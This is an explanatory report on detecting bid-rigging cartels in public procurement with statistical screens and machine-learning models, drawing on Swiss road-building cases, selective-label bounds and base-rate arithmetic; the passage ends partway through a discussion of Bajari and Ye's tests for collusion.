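# Detecting corruption and collusion from records that the wrongdoers helped to make

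## How wrongdoing shapes the records used to detect it

Competition authorities, tax offices and auditors look for corruption, fraud and collusion partly by searching records such as bids for public contracts, tax returns, company accounts and inspectors' reports. They may use a rule of thumb, a statistical test or a machine-learning model. Most of the machine-learning models learn from past cases labelled as rigged or clean, fraudulent or honest, and then search the remaining cases for similar ones. But the suspects wrote much of the record. Colluding firms write the bids, cheating companies keep their own books, and bribed inspectors sign the reports that later count as proof of honesty.

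Bid rigging is the clearest example of this difficulty. A group of firms, called a cartel, agrees on who will win a tender and what the others will bid. Public purchasing amounts to about 13% of GDP in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and common estimates put the overcharge from rigging at 15% to 30%, according to *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026).

### How a cartel rigs a sealed-bid tender

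In a sealed-bid tender, a public buyer, such as a town that wants a road resurfaced, publishes a specification and a deadline. Each firm submits a sealed price without knowing the others' bids. After the deadline, the buyer opens the bids, records who bid what, and usually awards the contract to the lowest bidder at the price it bid. The buyer often has an engineer's estimate of the cost to compare with the bids. Some buyers also set a reserve price, the highest price they will accept.

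Suppose five firms could do the work. The figures below are invented, in thousands of euros.

| Firm | Cost of the work | Bid in competition | Rigged bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 950 | 1,225 |
| B | 930 | 975 | 1,215 |
| C | 955 | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| D | 990 | 1,040 | 1,230 |
| E | 1,030 | 1,085 | 1,240 |

In competition, firm A wins at 950. It would like to bid more, but it does not know what the others will bid, and every extra thousand raises the risk of losing the job. A cartel removes that risk. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, describe the same two steps in four Swiss construction cartels: the members choose which firm will get the contract, called the designated winner, and then settle its price. In this example, the members choose firm C, perhaps because it has the least work on its books, and let it bid 1,180. The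 other four submit cover bids, which are meant to lose. The town pays 24% more than it would have in competition, firm C earns 225 on a job it would otherwise have lost, and the other firms wait for their turn to win.

A town's file on a rigged tender can look normal, with five bids, complete forms and a contract awarded to the lowest bidder. The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) describe cover bidding as a way to give "the appearance of genuine competition". Halvorson (2026), in *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement*, points out that officials check procurements one at a time for compliance, whereas collusion shows only across many tenders, firms and years. Cartels also use bid suppression, in which some members do not bid, so the record lacks a bid that competition would have produced.

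Still, the rigged column differs from the competitive one in spread as well as level. The firms that cover for C know its price and pick numbers a little above it, while competing firms start from their own costs, which vary. A common measure of spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. It is 5.3% for the competitive bids and 1.9% for the rigged ones. A statistic like this, when computed from market data to flag tenders or firms as suspicious, is called a screen.

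### How wrongdoing gets into the data

Wrongdoing distorts the records used to detect it in three ways. It alters the outcomes, it affects which cases get a label and what the label records, and it takes a different form when wrongdoers find out how the detector works.

Altered outcomes include both the bids and whatever officials later compute from them. If the town's engineer prices the road from the contracts of the last few years, and the cartel rigged those as well, the estimate will be near 1,200 and the rigged bid of 1,180 will look slightly cheap. A reserve price based on that estimate would not exclude it. Imhof and colleagues report this problem in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where road builders ran a cartel from January 1999 to March 2005. During the cartel, bids closely tracked the engineers' estimates or exceeded them. After it collapsed, the lowest bids were roughly 30 percentage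 points below the estimates, because the engineers had come to take cartel prices for normal ones. The OECD's guidelines list a winning bid far above the estimated value as a warning sign, but this sign is weak wherever the estimate already includes the overcharge. The guidelines also warn buyers that collusion can bias their market research.

Harrington and Imhof (2022), in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, are more hopeful about detection. They argue that collusion must change the process that generates prices to be profitable, and that this change can in principle be found. A careful cartel may raise prices slowly to avoid notice, but it gives up profit by doing so, and it could minimize the chance of detection only by leaving prices unchanged. However, an investigator needs data from both before and after a change to see it, and the Ticino firms colluded on virtually every contract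 for six years. Someone who looked only at Ticino in those years would have had almost no competitive tenders for comparison.

Labels are a separate problem, because a tender gets one only after something prompts an investigation. Until recently, competition agencies mostly found cartels through whistleblowers, complainants and leniency applicants (cartel members who confess in return for a lower fine or none), according to the UK government paper *Rigged bids, real costs*. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) calls leniency the most important detection method and reports that applications fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020. The labelled cartels are therefore mainly the ones that someone reported. Cartels whose members all profit and fear retaliation if they defect produce few confessions, and so few labels.

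It is hard to say how many cartels escape detection. Imhof and colleagues cite studies that put the chance of detection and conviction at around 10% to 20% a year. At a constant 15%, a cartel would have more than a one-in-three chance of lasting six years. But Harrington and Imhof insist that the cartels authorities have discovered give no information on how many others exist. Yearly estimates should therefore be treated with caution to the extent that they are based on discovered cartels.

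The labels are also lopsided. A confirmed case is a fraud, but an unconfirmed case may be honest, may never have been audited, or may be a fraud that an auditor missed. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) bases its model on this asymmetry. If an analyst trains a learning algorithm on all the unconfirmed cases as honest examples, these will include rigged tenders that escaped notice, often because the cover bids were convincing. The algorithm will then treat convincing cover bids as evidence of innocence. Bribed inspectors cause the same problem more directly, because they write the clean label themselves.

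Finally, adaptation is a change in wrongdoers' behaviour made to pass a known detector, and it can be very cheap. In the example above, the cartel could keep firm C at 1,180 and move the cover bids to 1,205, 1,260, 1,310 and 1,360. The town would pay the same, but the coefficient of variation would rise from 1.9% to 5.9%, a little above its value in competition. Harrington and Imhof argue that hiding costs the cartel money, but this applies much less to the spread of the cover bids than to the price. The OECD's note on screening explains that many competition authorities keep their screens secret for fear that cartels will adjust. Others announce them in the hope of scaring firms into quitting or confessing. Letters to 107 Japanese firms have since given direct evidence of what suspects do when told of a test.

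### Selective labels and how much they leave open

Labels are selective when they exist only for cases that someone chose to investigate, so the truth about the rest is unknown. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, and the released are not a random sample of the accused. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in evaluation, where the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

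The problem has an exact form. Let X stand for what is known about a tender before anyone investigates: the number of bidders, say, and the spread of their bids. Let Y be 1 if the tender was rigged and 0 if it was clean. Let D be 1 if an authority investigated it and 0 if not. The quantity of interest is P(Y=1|X), the share of rigged tenders among all those with features X. By the law of total probability it splits into an investigated part and an uninvestigated part:

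P(Y=1|X) = P(Y=1|X, D=1) · P(D=1|X) + P(Y=1|X, D=0) · P(D=0|X)

The files give three of the four terms on the right, at least if investigators always reach the right verdict: the share of investigated tenders that were rigged, the share of tenders that the authority investigated, and the share it did not. The fourth term, P(Y=1|X, D=0), is the share of uninvestigated tenders that were rigged, which cannot be calculated from the files. A model trained on labelled cases estimates P(Y=1|X, D=1). De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe such a model as predicting whether a thing is likely given that a human already thought it likely.

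Take 10,000 tenders with similar features. The authority investigates 300 of them and finds 150 rigged. Half of the investigated tenders were rigged, and the investigated ones are 3% of the total, so the formula becomes

share rigged = 0.50 × 0.03 + q × 0.97 = 0.015 + 0.97q

where q is the unknown share among the other 9,700. If every one of those was clean, q is 0 and cartels rigged 1.5% of all the tenders. If every one was rigged, q is 1 and the share is 98.5%. Any figure in between fits the files equally well.

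These limits are the worst-case bounds that the economist Charles Manski first worked out in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that without assumptions the width of the range always equals the probability that an outcome is missing, here 97%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) introduces the same result with a survey of homeless people, some of whom interviewers could not find again six months later. Those outcomes were missing by accident, because of the hardship of people's lives. In a cartel case, outcomes are missing partly because the firms worked to keep them hidden, which makes it harder to assume that they resemble the observed ones.

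Analysts must add an assumption to get a single number, and the result depends almost entirely on which one they choose. The estimated rigging rate is 1.5% if every uninvestigated tender was clean, but 50% if the investigated tenders are typical of all tenders. The second assumption is hard to defend because authorities investigate what looks suspicious. A weaker assumption is that rigging is no more common among the tenders they passed over than among those they chose, which caps q at 0.5 and leaves a range from 1.5% to 50%. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. Even the weaker assumption is open to doubt when the cleverest cartels look least suspicious.

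A bigger database from the same process would not narrow the range. With a hundred times as many tenders, the authority would have records of a million tenders, 30,000 investigations and 15,000 findings of rigging, and the range would still run from 1.5% to 98.5%. The estimated 50% rate of rigging among investigated tenders would become more precise, with its margin of error falling from nearly 6 percentage points either way to about 0.6. But investigated tenders make up only 3% of the total, and the rate among the other 97% would still be unknown, because each new batch brings its own uninvestigated tenders. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from an identification problem, which only better data can reduce.

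Investigating more tenders would improve the data only slowly, since doubling the number of investigations would cut the width of the range from 97 to 94 points. Changing how the authority picks its cases would help far more. For the same effort as before, it could draw 300 tenders at random, regardless of suspicion. If it found 15 of them rigged, it could estimate that 5% of all 10,000 were rigged, give or take about 2.5 points.

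That calculation, like the bounds, assumes that an investigation uncovers the truth. If investigators miss a quarter of the rigged tenders they examine, the 150 findings imply 200 rigged tenders, and the range moves to between 2% and 99%. If the miss rate is unknown, all 300 may have been rigged, and the upper end rises to 100%. The fraud model mentioned above assumes the same miss rate for every unit and estimates it along with everything else. A single rate is hard to believe for cartels, because investigators are more likely to miss a cartel that prepares its paperwork well.

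The range is widest for kinds of tender that no authority ever looks into, where P(D=0|X) is 1 and the share of rigged tenders can be anything from 0% to 100%. Standard corrections for unrepresentative samples require every case to have had some chance of being labelled, because a model can only extrapolate to a group without labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this requirement is rarely reasonable under selective labels. They propose accepting the experts' verdict wherever the experts consistently agree. This may suit the child-protection hotline they studied, but in procurement it would mean counting as clean every kind of tender that nobody ever suspected. Other corrections have been tested most fully on United States tax audits.

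### Accuracy and the base rate

Selective labels also make it harder to judge how good a screen is. Huber and Imhof trained two machine-learning methods on screens from 584 Swiss tenders, and both classified 84% correctly in data held back from training. One method missed 14% of the rigged tenders (false negatives) and wrongly flagged 18% of the clean ones (false positives). For the other, the figures were 17% and 15%.

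In the Swiss sample, 51% of the tenders were rigged. That mix is sensible for training a model, but it doesn't show the base rate, the share of all cases in which wrongdoing took place. Suppose the base rate is 5%. Of 10,000 tenders, 500 are rigged, and the screen flags 420 of them. It also wrongly flags 16% of the 9,500 clean tenders, or 1,520. Only 420 of the 1,940 flagged tenders, about 22%, are therefore rigged, even though the screen is right on 84% of all tenders. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a screen that never flagged anything would be right on 95% of them.

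| Share of tenders rigged | Rigged tenders flagged, of 10,000 in all | Clean tenders flagged, of 10,000 in all | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 4,284 | 784 | 85% |
| 20% | 1,680 | 1,280 | 57% |
| 5% | 420 | 1,520 | 22% |
| 1% | 84 | 1,584 | 5% |

Honest firms produce suspicious patterns for ordinary reasons. The OECD's guidelines give the examples of a company that was too busy to bid and one that bid high because it estimated the cost differently. Korea's competition authority ran into this problem with BRIAS, a system launched in 2006 that scores public tenders for the likelihood of rigging. According to the OECD's note on screening, so many tenders received high scores that the authority had difficulty choosing which to investigate. It had improved the system by 2018, and 13 of the 16 cases that it investigated and punished with the help of BRIAS between 2007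 and 2021 date from 2018 or later.

One remedy is to require more evidence before flagging a tender. Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues (2023), in *The value of screening tools in cartel cases*, treat false positives as one of the main problems with screens and show that using several screens together can reduce them. Suppose two screens are each right 84% of the time on both rigged and clean tenders, and their errors are independent. Among 10,000 tenders, 5% of them rigged, both screens would flag about 353 rigged tenders and 243 clean ones, so 59% of the double flags would be right. But requiring both flags would miss 147 rigged tenders, up from 80 with one screen. Real screens will do worse because they all use the same bids and tend to err on the same tenders. Huber and Imhof found the same trade-off when they raised the predicted probability at which their models classify a tender as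 rigged, with false negatives rising much faster than false positives fell.

To know what share of its flags are right, an authority needs the base rate, which selective labels leave uncertain. Under the worst-case bounds from the 300 investigations, that share could be anywhere from 7% to more than 99%. Surveys of suspicious patterns do not establish the base rate either. Halvorson reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found signs of complementary bidding, another name for cover bidding, in at least a third of the highway contracts it examined, but an unknown share of those signs will be false alarms.

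An analyst who trusted the screen's error rates could try to estimate the base rate of collusion, p, from the share of tenders flagged. If the screen flags 19.4% of all tenders, then 0.84p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.194, so p is 5%. This estimate depends heavily on the 16% false positive rate, which was estimated from tenders from four cartels that had already been discovered. If the false positive rate were 18%, as it is for one of Huber and Imhof's two methods, the same share of flagged tenders would give a base rate of about 2%.

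## Swiss road building: learning from cartels already convicted

Those four cartels all worked in Swiss road building, and one of them was discovered through a screen. Switzerland's Competition Commission had depended on whistleblowers and leniency applicants for its recent cases, and in 2008 it started a project to find cartels on its own. *Screening for Bid-rigging* (Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, 2017) describes the resulting method. The method had to use records that the Commission could get without contacting the firms, because a cartel that hears of an inquiry can destroy the evidence. It had only to give the Commission good enough grounds to open an investigation, not to prove collusion.

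The researchers began with one canton's yearly lists of the contracts it had awarded, which gave the winner and the price but no losing bids. For 282 road contracts from 2004 to 2010, the canton could also supply the record of the bid opening, with every bidder's name and price. These contracts, none of which had been labelled as rigged or clean, were worth 216 million francs and drew 1,491 bids from 138 firms.

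### What the screens measure

Besides the coefficient of variation, the researchers used a screen of their own, based on a pattern in earlier Swiss cases. The winning bid had often been well below the second, while the losing bids were close together. Swiss buyers weigh quality and environmental criteria as well as price, so a cartel needs a safe gap between its designated winner and the next bid, which witnesses put at 3% to 5%. The firms submitting cover bids want to lose without looking overpriced to the buyer, so they keep their bids close to one another.

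Write the bids in a tender in rising order as b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, with mean m and standard deviation s, and let s_L be the standard deviation of the losing bids alone. The main screens are:

- coefficient of variation = s / m
- relative distance = (b₂ − b₁) / s_L
- normalized distance = (b₂ − b₁) / [(bₙ − b₁) / (n − 1)]
- skewness = n / [(n − 1)(n − 2)] × the sum of ((bᵢ − m) / s)³ over all bids

The normalized distance is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the average gap between adjacent bids. Skewness is negative when a low bid stands apart from a cluster of higher ones.

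In the invented tender for a town's road, the competitive bids were 950, 975, 1,000, 1,040 and 1,085. The two lowest are 25 apart and the losing bids have a standard deviation of 48.1, so the relative distance is 25 / 48.1, or 0.52. The rigged bids were 1,180, 1,215, 1,225, 1,230 and 1,240. The two lowest are 35 apart and the losing bids have a standard deviation of 10.4, so the relative distance is 3.36. The table shows these values beside the averages that Huber and Imhof report for their 584 real tenders.

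| Screen | Invented competitive tender | Invented rigged tender | Average of 285 clean tenders | Average of 299 rigged tenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 5.3% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Relative distance | 0.52 | 3.36 | 0.83 | 2.69 |
| Normalized distance | 0.74 | 2.33 | 1.01 | 2.23 |
| Skewness | 0.51 | −1.43 | 0.27 | −0.58 |
| Gap between the two lowest bids, as a share of the lowest | 2.6% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 3.9% |

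The last row shows that the gap was, on average, wider in the clean tenders than in the rigged ones. A buyer would therefore learn little from a wide gap alone, which is why the gap has to be divided by another measure.

### From 282 tenders to eight firms

Neither screen gave a clear result for the canton as a whole, and no period stood out. Bids were closer in tenders where the buyer had invited a few firms than in open tenders, with an average coefficient of variation of 5.8% against 8.1%, but this was only a weak hint of collusion. Imhof and colleagues reasoned that a cartel covering one region, or only some of the contracts, would not show up in the cantonal average, so they looked for a suspicious subset of tenders and firms.

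The researchers took their thresholds from convicted cartels. The average coefficient of variation had been about 3% during the Ticino cartel and about 6% during a looser cartel in Aargau. They therefore flagged every tender with a coefficient of variation of 6% or less and a relative distance above 1, which gave 80 tenders, or 28% of the total. A much stricter pair of thresholds (3% and 1.3) gave 38. Under both pairs, and under a third in between, the same 17 firms had bid for at least a tenth of the flagged tenders.

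The next step was to count how often those firms bid against each other. One had bid for 17 flagged tenders, and another had bid against it in 16 of them. Excluding firms that rarely bid against the others left two groups, and the more closely connected one had six members. Twenty-one of the flagged tenders were in a single region, partly cut off from the rest of the canton by hills, and the six firms had won 19 of them, alone or in consortia. Contract sizes and numbers of bidders were much the same there as elsewhere, so they could not explain the pattern.

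Finally, the researchers tested for bid rotation, in which cartel members take turns to win. They rescaled each tender so that the lowest bid was 0 and the highest 1, then plotted the bids of each pair of firms against each other. If two firms compete, both should score near 0 in some tenders. That corner of the plots was almost empty, and hardly any losing bid scored below 0.4. But the researchers had already selected these tenders for a wide gap above the lowest bid, which weakens this evidence. The two firms in each pair had also lost to each other about equally often, which is stronger evidence because the screens did not select for it.

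The Commission opened an investigation in 2013. House searches produced proof of collusion, and in 2016 it fined eight firms in the See-Gaster region a total of about 5 million francs. Four of them appealed.

Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, summarize what the investigators found. The members met once or twice a month and circulated a table of upcoming contracts, on which each firm marked the contracts it wanted with one star and those it wanted badly with two. They agreed on prices in separate meetings and generally kept the cover bids at least 2% to 3% above the winner's. Between 2004 and 2009 they discussed more than 400 contracts, and the Commission proved that they had tried to rig at least 200.

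The screen missed two of the eight firms. One never bid for the canton's own contracts, and the other was too small to reach the cut-off of a tenth of the flagged tenders. The screen was also late. The cartel had stopped in June 2009, after the Commission raided firms in Aargau, about four years before the See-Gaster case opened.

### Training a model on four cartels

In See-Gaster, people chose the thresholds by looking at earlier convictions. In supervised learning, an algorithm makes that choice by fitting a rule to cases already known to be rigged or clean. Huber and Imhof took tenders from four cartels, those in Ticino and See-Gaster and two that they do not name. They labelled a tender rigged if it fell within a cartel's active period and clean if it came after the cartel had collapsed or the Commission had opened its investigation. They described each tender by eight screens, the number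 of bidders, and the average bid, which stands in for contract size.

The researchers trained two models on a random three-quarters of the tenders and tested them on the rest. One was a lasso logit regression. An ordinary logit regression multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The lasso also penalizes the total size of the coefficients, so that weak predictors end up with a coefficient of exactly zero. This was useful because squares and products of the ten numbers brought the list of predictors to 65. To set the penalty, the researchers split the training tenders into 15 parts and measured the model's error on each part after fitting it to the other 14.

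The other model, an ensemble, took a weighted average of the predictions of three algorithms. Two combine many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the screens, and the third is a neural network. Each model flagged a test tender if its predicted probability of rigging was at least 0.5. The 84% accuracy is an average over 100 such random splits.

They also fitted a plain logit with just two screens, which is small enough to work by hand:

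score = 1.74 + 0.89 × normalized distance − 0.61 × coefficient of variation (in %)

The probability of rigging is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The invented competitive tender has a score of −0.83 and a probability of 30%, while the rigged one has a score of 2.66 and a probability of 93%. If the cartel keeps its price but spreads out its cover bids, as in the earlier example of adaptation, the probability drops to 21%, lower than for the competitive tender.

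A random split puts tenders from the same cartel in both the training and test data, so part of the 84% may come from the models learning a particular cartel's habits. A harder test is to train the models on three cartels and apply them to the fourth. The lasso then classified 81% of tenders correctly and the ensemble 85%. The ensemble caught 97% of the rigged tenders but wrongly flagged 25% of the clean ones. Even this test is fairly easy, because all four cartels built Swiss roads under similar rules.

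The error rates also depend on which clean tenders go into the sample. In a 2018 version of the study, Huber and Imhof used almost the same rigged tenders but about a hundred fewer clean ones. In that version, the lasso wrongly flagged 31% of the clean tenders and missed 9% of the rigged ones, compared with 18% and 14% in the published version.

### The price of a stricter threshold

An authority that worries about accusing honest firms can require a higher predicted probability of collusion before it flags a tender. At a threshold of 0.7, both models wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean tenders but missed about 30% of the rigged ones. At 0.8 they missed 40% to 45%. Huber and Imhof recommend staying between 0.5 and 0.7.

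Much of this imbalance follows from arithmetic. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes the flag from every tender with a predicted probability between those values. If the probabilities are accurate, 50% to 70% of those tenders are rigged, so for each clean tender that loses its flag, between 1 and 2.3 rigged ones do too. When the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8, between 2.3 and 4 do. Because the sample holds about as many rigged tenders as clean ones, the false negative rate has to rise faster than the false positive rate falls.

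The trade-off is quite different in a real market. If only 5% of tenders are rigged, a tender to which these models assign a 60% probability of rigging has about a 7% chance of being rigged, and removing the flags from such tenders spares about 13 honest ones for each rigged one missed. A strict threshold therefore makes more sense for screening a whole market than the Swiss sample suggests. Most flags would still be wrong, however, because rigged tenders are so rare. At the same 5% rate, about 27% of flags would be right with a threshold of 0.7, compared with 22% at 0.5.

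### Cartels that some bidders had not joined

In all of Huber and Imhof's rigged tenders, every bidder belonged to the cartel. Cartel members often bid against outsiders, though, and a single outsider's bid can cause the screens to miss the collusion. Suppose a sixth firm, outside the cartel, bids 1,400 in the invented rigged tender. The coefficient of variation rises from 1.9% to 6.2%, and the relative distance falls from 3.36 to 0.45. Under the See-Gaster thresholds, neither measure now flags the tender as suspicious.

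Wallimann and colleagues get around this by computing each screen for every possible group of three or four bids within a tender. Six bids contain 20 groups of three and 15 groups of four, some of which exclude the outsider. The model receives the mean, median, minimum and maximum of each screen across the groups. In the example, the four cover bids have the lowest coefficient of variation of any group of four, at 0.8%. In the competitive tender, no group of four is below 3.9%. The method is weaker in large tenders because ten bids contain 210 groups of four, and a few honest bids will lie close together by chance.

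To test the idea, the researchers used freedom of information law to obtain the Commission's bid data on See-Gaster and on a cartel in Graubünden. They compared a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, with the fixed thresholds from See-Gaster. Rigged and clean tenders counted equally, so guessing would score 50%.

| Cartel members' share of the bids in rigged tenders | Fixed thresholds | Random forest, screens on all bids | Random forest, screens on groups of bids as well |
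|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| 88% | 49.4% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| 79% | 51.1% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| 71% | 52.4% | 61.2% | 64.5% |

The groups add three to five percentage points when outsiders are present and nothing otherwise. In a simulation that added artificial outsiders' bids to the Ticino tenders, the gain reached ten points. The researchers suspect the difference arises because members of real cartels bid more competitively, or give up on a contract, when they expect outsiders.

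Surprisingly, the fixed thresholds that had exposed See-Gaster caught only a third of the rigged tenders even where every bidder was in the cartel, and between 9% and 15% where outsiders also bid. An authority can still find a cartel with a screen that misses most of the rigged tenders, because it needs only enough flagged tenders to show that the same firms repeatedly appear in the same place. A firm that rigs one contract with a firm it has never worked with would not leave this pattern.

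### What "rigged" and "clean" mean here

Tenders are labelled as rigged based on the Commission's findings, which affects what a model can learn. Half of the rigged tenders in Huber and Imhof's data come from Ticino, a highly organized cartel with weekly meetings and a written agreement, so a model trained on them mostly learns what bids look like when everyone takes part and keeps to the plan. Looser cartels contribute fewer examples. The See-Gaster examples are also partly circular. The Commission found that cartel because its bids were close together, with a wide gap between the lowest bid and the rest, and its tenders were then used as examples of rigged bidding. They make up only 19 of the 299 rigged tenders in Huber and Imhof's data, but a larger share of those that Wallimann and colleagues used.

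Some "rigged" labels may also be wrong. Wallimann and colleagues received data on which bidders belonged to a cartel and whether a tender fell in the cartel period. But the See-Gaster members sometimes agreed to leave a contract open to competition, mostly when many outsiders were likely to bid. A label based on dates and membership would count such a tender as rigged, and a model that correctly called it competitive would be scored as wrong. This could partly explain the poor results in the table's bottom rows.

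When the clean tenders come from the period after a cartel broke up, the firms, roads and buyers are largely the same as before, so differences between the collusive and clean tenders are likely to come from the collusion. However, the firms now know an authority is watching or have just fallen out with one another, and they may bid further apart than firms in a settled competitive market. Anything else that changed at the same time, such as the price of bitumen, also affects the comparison. A model trained this way has no data from markets without a past cartel, so its false positive rate there is unknown.

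Huber and Imhof left out tenders whose status was in doubt. They fairly describe the result as an uncontaminated sample and a near-ideal laboratory, but the 84% accuracy was therefore measured on the clearest cases. To allow for mistakes in the labels, they flipped 15% of them at random, and accuracy fell to 73% for the lasso and 74% for the ensemble. If they also flipped labels in the test tenders, as their description suggests, most of that fall comes from scoring correct predictions against wrong labels. A model that was right 84% of the time would agree with the altered labels in 0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.15 of cases, or 74%. Random mistakes therefore seem to do little harm. Mistakes in real files are unlikely to be random, though, because a cartel with convincing cover bids is more likely to be labelled competitive than one with clumsy bids.

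### From a flag to an investigation, and the case in Jura

A flag on one tender does not prove collusion, and the Commission needs reasonable grounds to suspect a cartel before it opens an investigation. Huber and Imhof suggest using the share of tenders flagged in a given period. Above 50%, an authority might investigate at once. Between 20% and 50%, it should first look for a stable group of firms, a common region and signs of rotation, as in See-Gaster. The 20% limit is low. If the method wrongly flags 16% of competitive tenders and misses 16% of rigged ones, it would flag 16% of tenders in a market without any cartel, and a flagged share of 20% would imply that only about 6% were rigged.

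There is no sign that the Commission's investigation into civil engineering and building work in the canton of Jura started this way. The Commission opened it in November 2025 against six firms suspected of coordinating bids and prices for several years, and searched several of them. In February 2026 it extended the case to 20 firms and more than 150 tenders from 2016 to 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Investigation into price fixing expands to 20 Swiss construction firms*. All the firms are presumed innocent.

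No public account of the case mentions data screening. Strebel and Koch, in *COMCO launches Investigation into possible Bid-rigging in the Canton of Jura*, report that the Commission had received indications about the six firms, but they do not name the source. The extension to 20 firms resulted from the investigation itself. Oderbolz, Rutz and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Bid Rigging*, discuss both Jura and bid screening without connecting the two, although Rutz had helped to develop the See-Gaster method. The Commission may still have used a screen, since an authority has reasons to keep its methods quiet, but there is no evidence that it did. Investigations can also depend heavily on information from the firms themselves. In June 2026 the Commission widened an investigation in the Moesa region of Graubünden to nine companies after one of those already under investigation supplied new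 information, as La Télé's *La Comco étend son enquête sur cartels de soumission* (2026) reports.

Some screening takes place in Switzerland on a small scale. Oderbolz and colleagues built a tool for one canton that checks tenders with the coefficient of variation and the relative distance, and they say it has run successfully for several years. They know of no Swiss machine-learning project comparable to those of the competition authorities in Brazil, Spain and the United Kingdom. They attribute this to the lack of a central dataset, since the cantons keep their own procurement records. The Jura investigation may eventually add more labelled tenders, but such investigations normally take about three years, so a verdict is unlikely before late 2028.

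## Ticino: a cartel whose bids looked competitive

The Ticino road builders put their cartel agreement in writing. Their tenders make up half of the rigged ones in Huber and Imhof's data. The Swiss Competition Commission (2008) published the agreement with its decision. Imhof and colleagues compared it with the bids and found that two well-known tests for collusion would have classified most of the firms as competing.

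### The convention

Ticino's paving firms had run a cartel since the 1950s, but by 1998 it had given way to a price war that threatened some of them with bankruptcy, according to *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (Imhof, 2017). On 15 December 1998 they adopted a thirteen-article agreement, known as the convention, whose stated purpose was to guarantee good work and "an appropriate price level".

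Owners or senior managers of the firms had to meet every week. They went through all public tenders, and all private jobs above 20,000 francs, that were due by the end of the following week. They chose each designated winner mainly by workload, giving priority to firms with few contracts on their books. Distance to the site mattered most for contracts up to 500,000 francs. If the members disagreed, they held a secret ballot in which the interested firms abstained.

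The cartel measured workload by keeping a running quota for each firm. The first million francs of a contract counted in full, the second at 90%, the third at 80%, the fourth at 60% and the rest at 50%. A contract worth 2.5 million therefore added 2.3 million to the winner's quota. The other firms then had priority until they caught up, without any money passing between the firms.

The convention also regulated the losing bids. Every bidder had to work out a full bid before the meeting, where the members agreed on the lowest bid. Any firm that had calculated a lower one raised it. Losing bids needed a justifiable cost calculation for every item, no two could be identical, and some had to be good enough for the buyer to consider. An official who checked one would have found a genuine calculation with inflated figures.

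Firms had a strong reason to obey, because a firm that broke with the cartel risked losing its main input, asphalt, which can make up 50% to 80% of the price of paving work. Twelve of the firms jointly controlled 60% to 80% of the canton's asphalt production, and the convention forbade them to supply outsiders. Crews must lay asphalt hot, within about an hour and a half of mixing, which limits a plant's reach to 50 to 80 kilometres.

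The cartel came to light without a screen. Local politicians complained to the Commission that roads seemed too expensive, and the Commission found that road-building prices in Ticino had kept rising in 2002 while they fell in the rest of Switzerland. The firms reported themselves and stopped colluding before a new law introduced direct fines in April 2005, so when the Commission ruled against them in 2007, it could not fine them. Imhof estimates that they would otherwise have paid about 30 million francs.

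The labels in the Ticino data are unusually reliable because they are based on a confession and a written agreement that covered every bidder. The data include 183 rigged tenders with 1,060 bids. Imhof and colleagues treat as competitive another 40 tenders, with 229 bids, from the 13 months after the cartel collapsed.

### Contracts went to the firms with low costs

In Ticino, costs mattered more than turn-taking in deciding which cartel member won a contract, although a cartel without side payments might be expected to take turns whatever its members' costs. Imhof and colleagues trained an ensemble model to tell the lowest bid in a tender from the second lowest. It was right 70% of the time when given the firms' distances and backlogs. When given only measures of turn-taking, such as how long each firm had waited since its last contract, it was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

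Distance from the site was the most consistent predictor. Backlog mattered only when the researchers included joint bids by consortia, although the convention normally put workload first. This may be because the data leave out private jobs, so the researchers saw only part of each firm's order book. The losing bids also followed costs, as firms further from the site tended to bid higher. We would expect the same patterns from competing firms.

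### Two tests of competition

The economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye published their tests in 2003. They start from the idea that a competing firm bases its bid on its own costs and on what it can guess about its rivals' costs. Imhof and colleagues estimate this relationship with a regression:

ln(bid of firm i in tender t) = aₜ + gᵢ + β₁ᵢ · own distance + β₂ᵢ · own backlog + β₃ᵢ · nearest rival's distance + β₄ᵢ · smallest rival backlog + eᵢₜ

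Distances and backlogs are in logarithms. The constant aₜ for each tender captures the size of the job and anything else that affects all its bids equally, and gᵢ is a constant for each firm. The residual eᵢₜ is the part of the bid that the regression does not explain.

The conditional independence test checks whether two firms' residuals are correlated. Competing firms do not know each other's bids, so once the regression has accounted for costs, their residuals should be unrelated. If r is the correlation between the two firms' residuals over the T tenders in which both bid, the test statistic is r × √((T − 2) / (1 − r²)). One pair of firms in Ticino both bid in 38 rigged tenders, and their residuals had a correlation of −0.59. This gives a statistic of −4.4, which would almost never happen by chance, so the pair fails the test. Another pair both bid in 42 rigged tenders, but their correlation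 was −0.03, so they pass.

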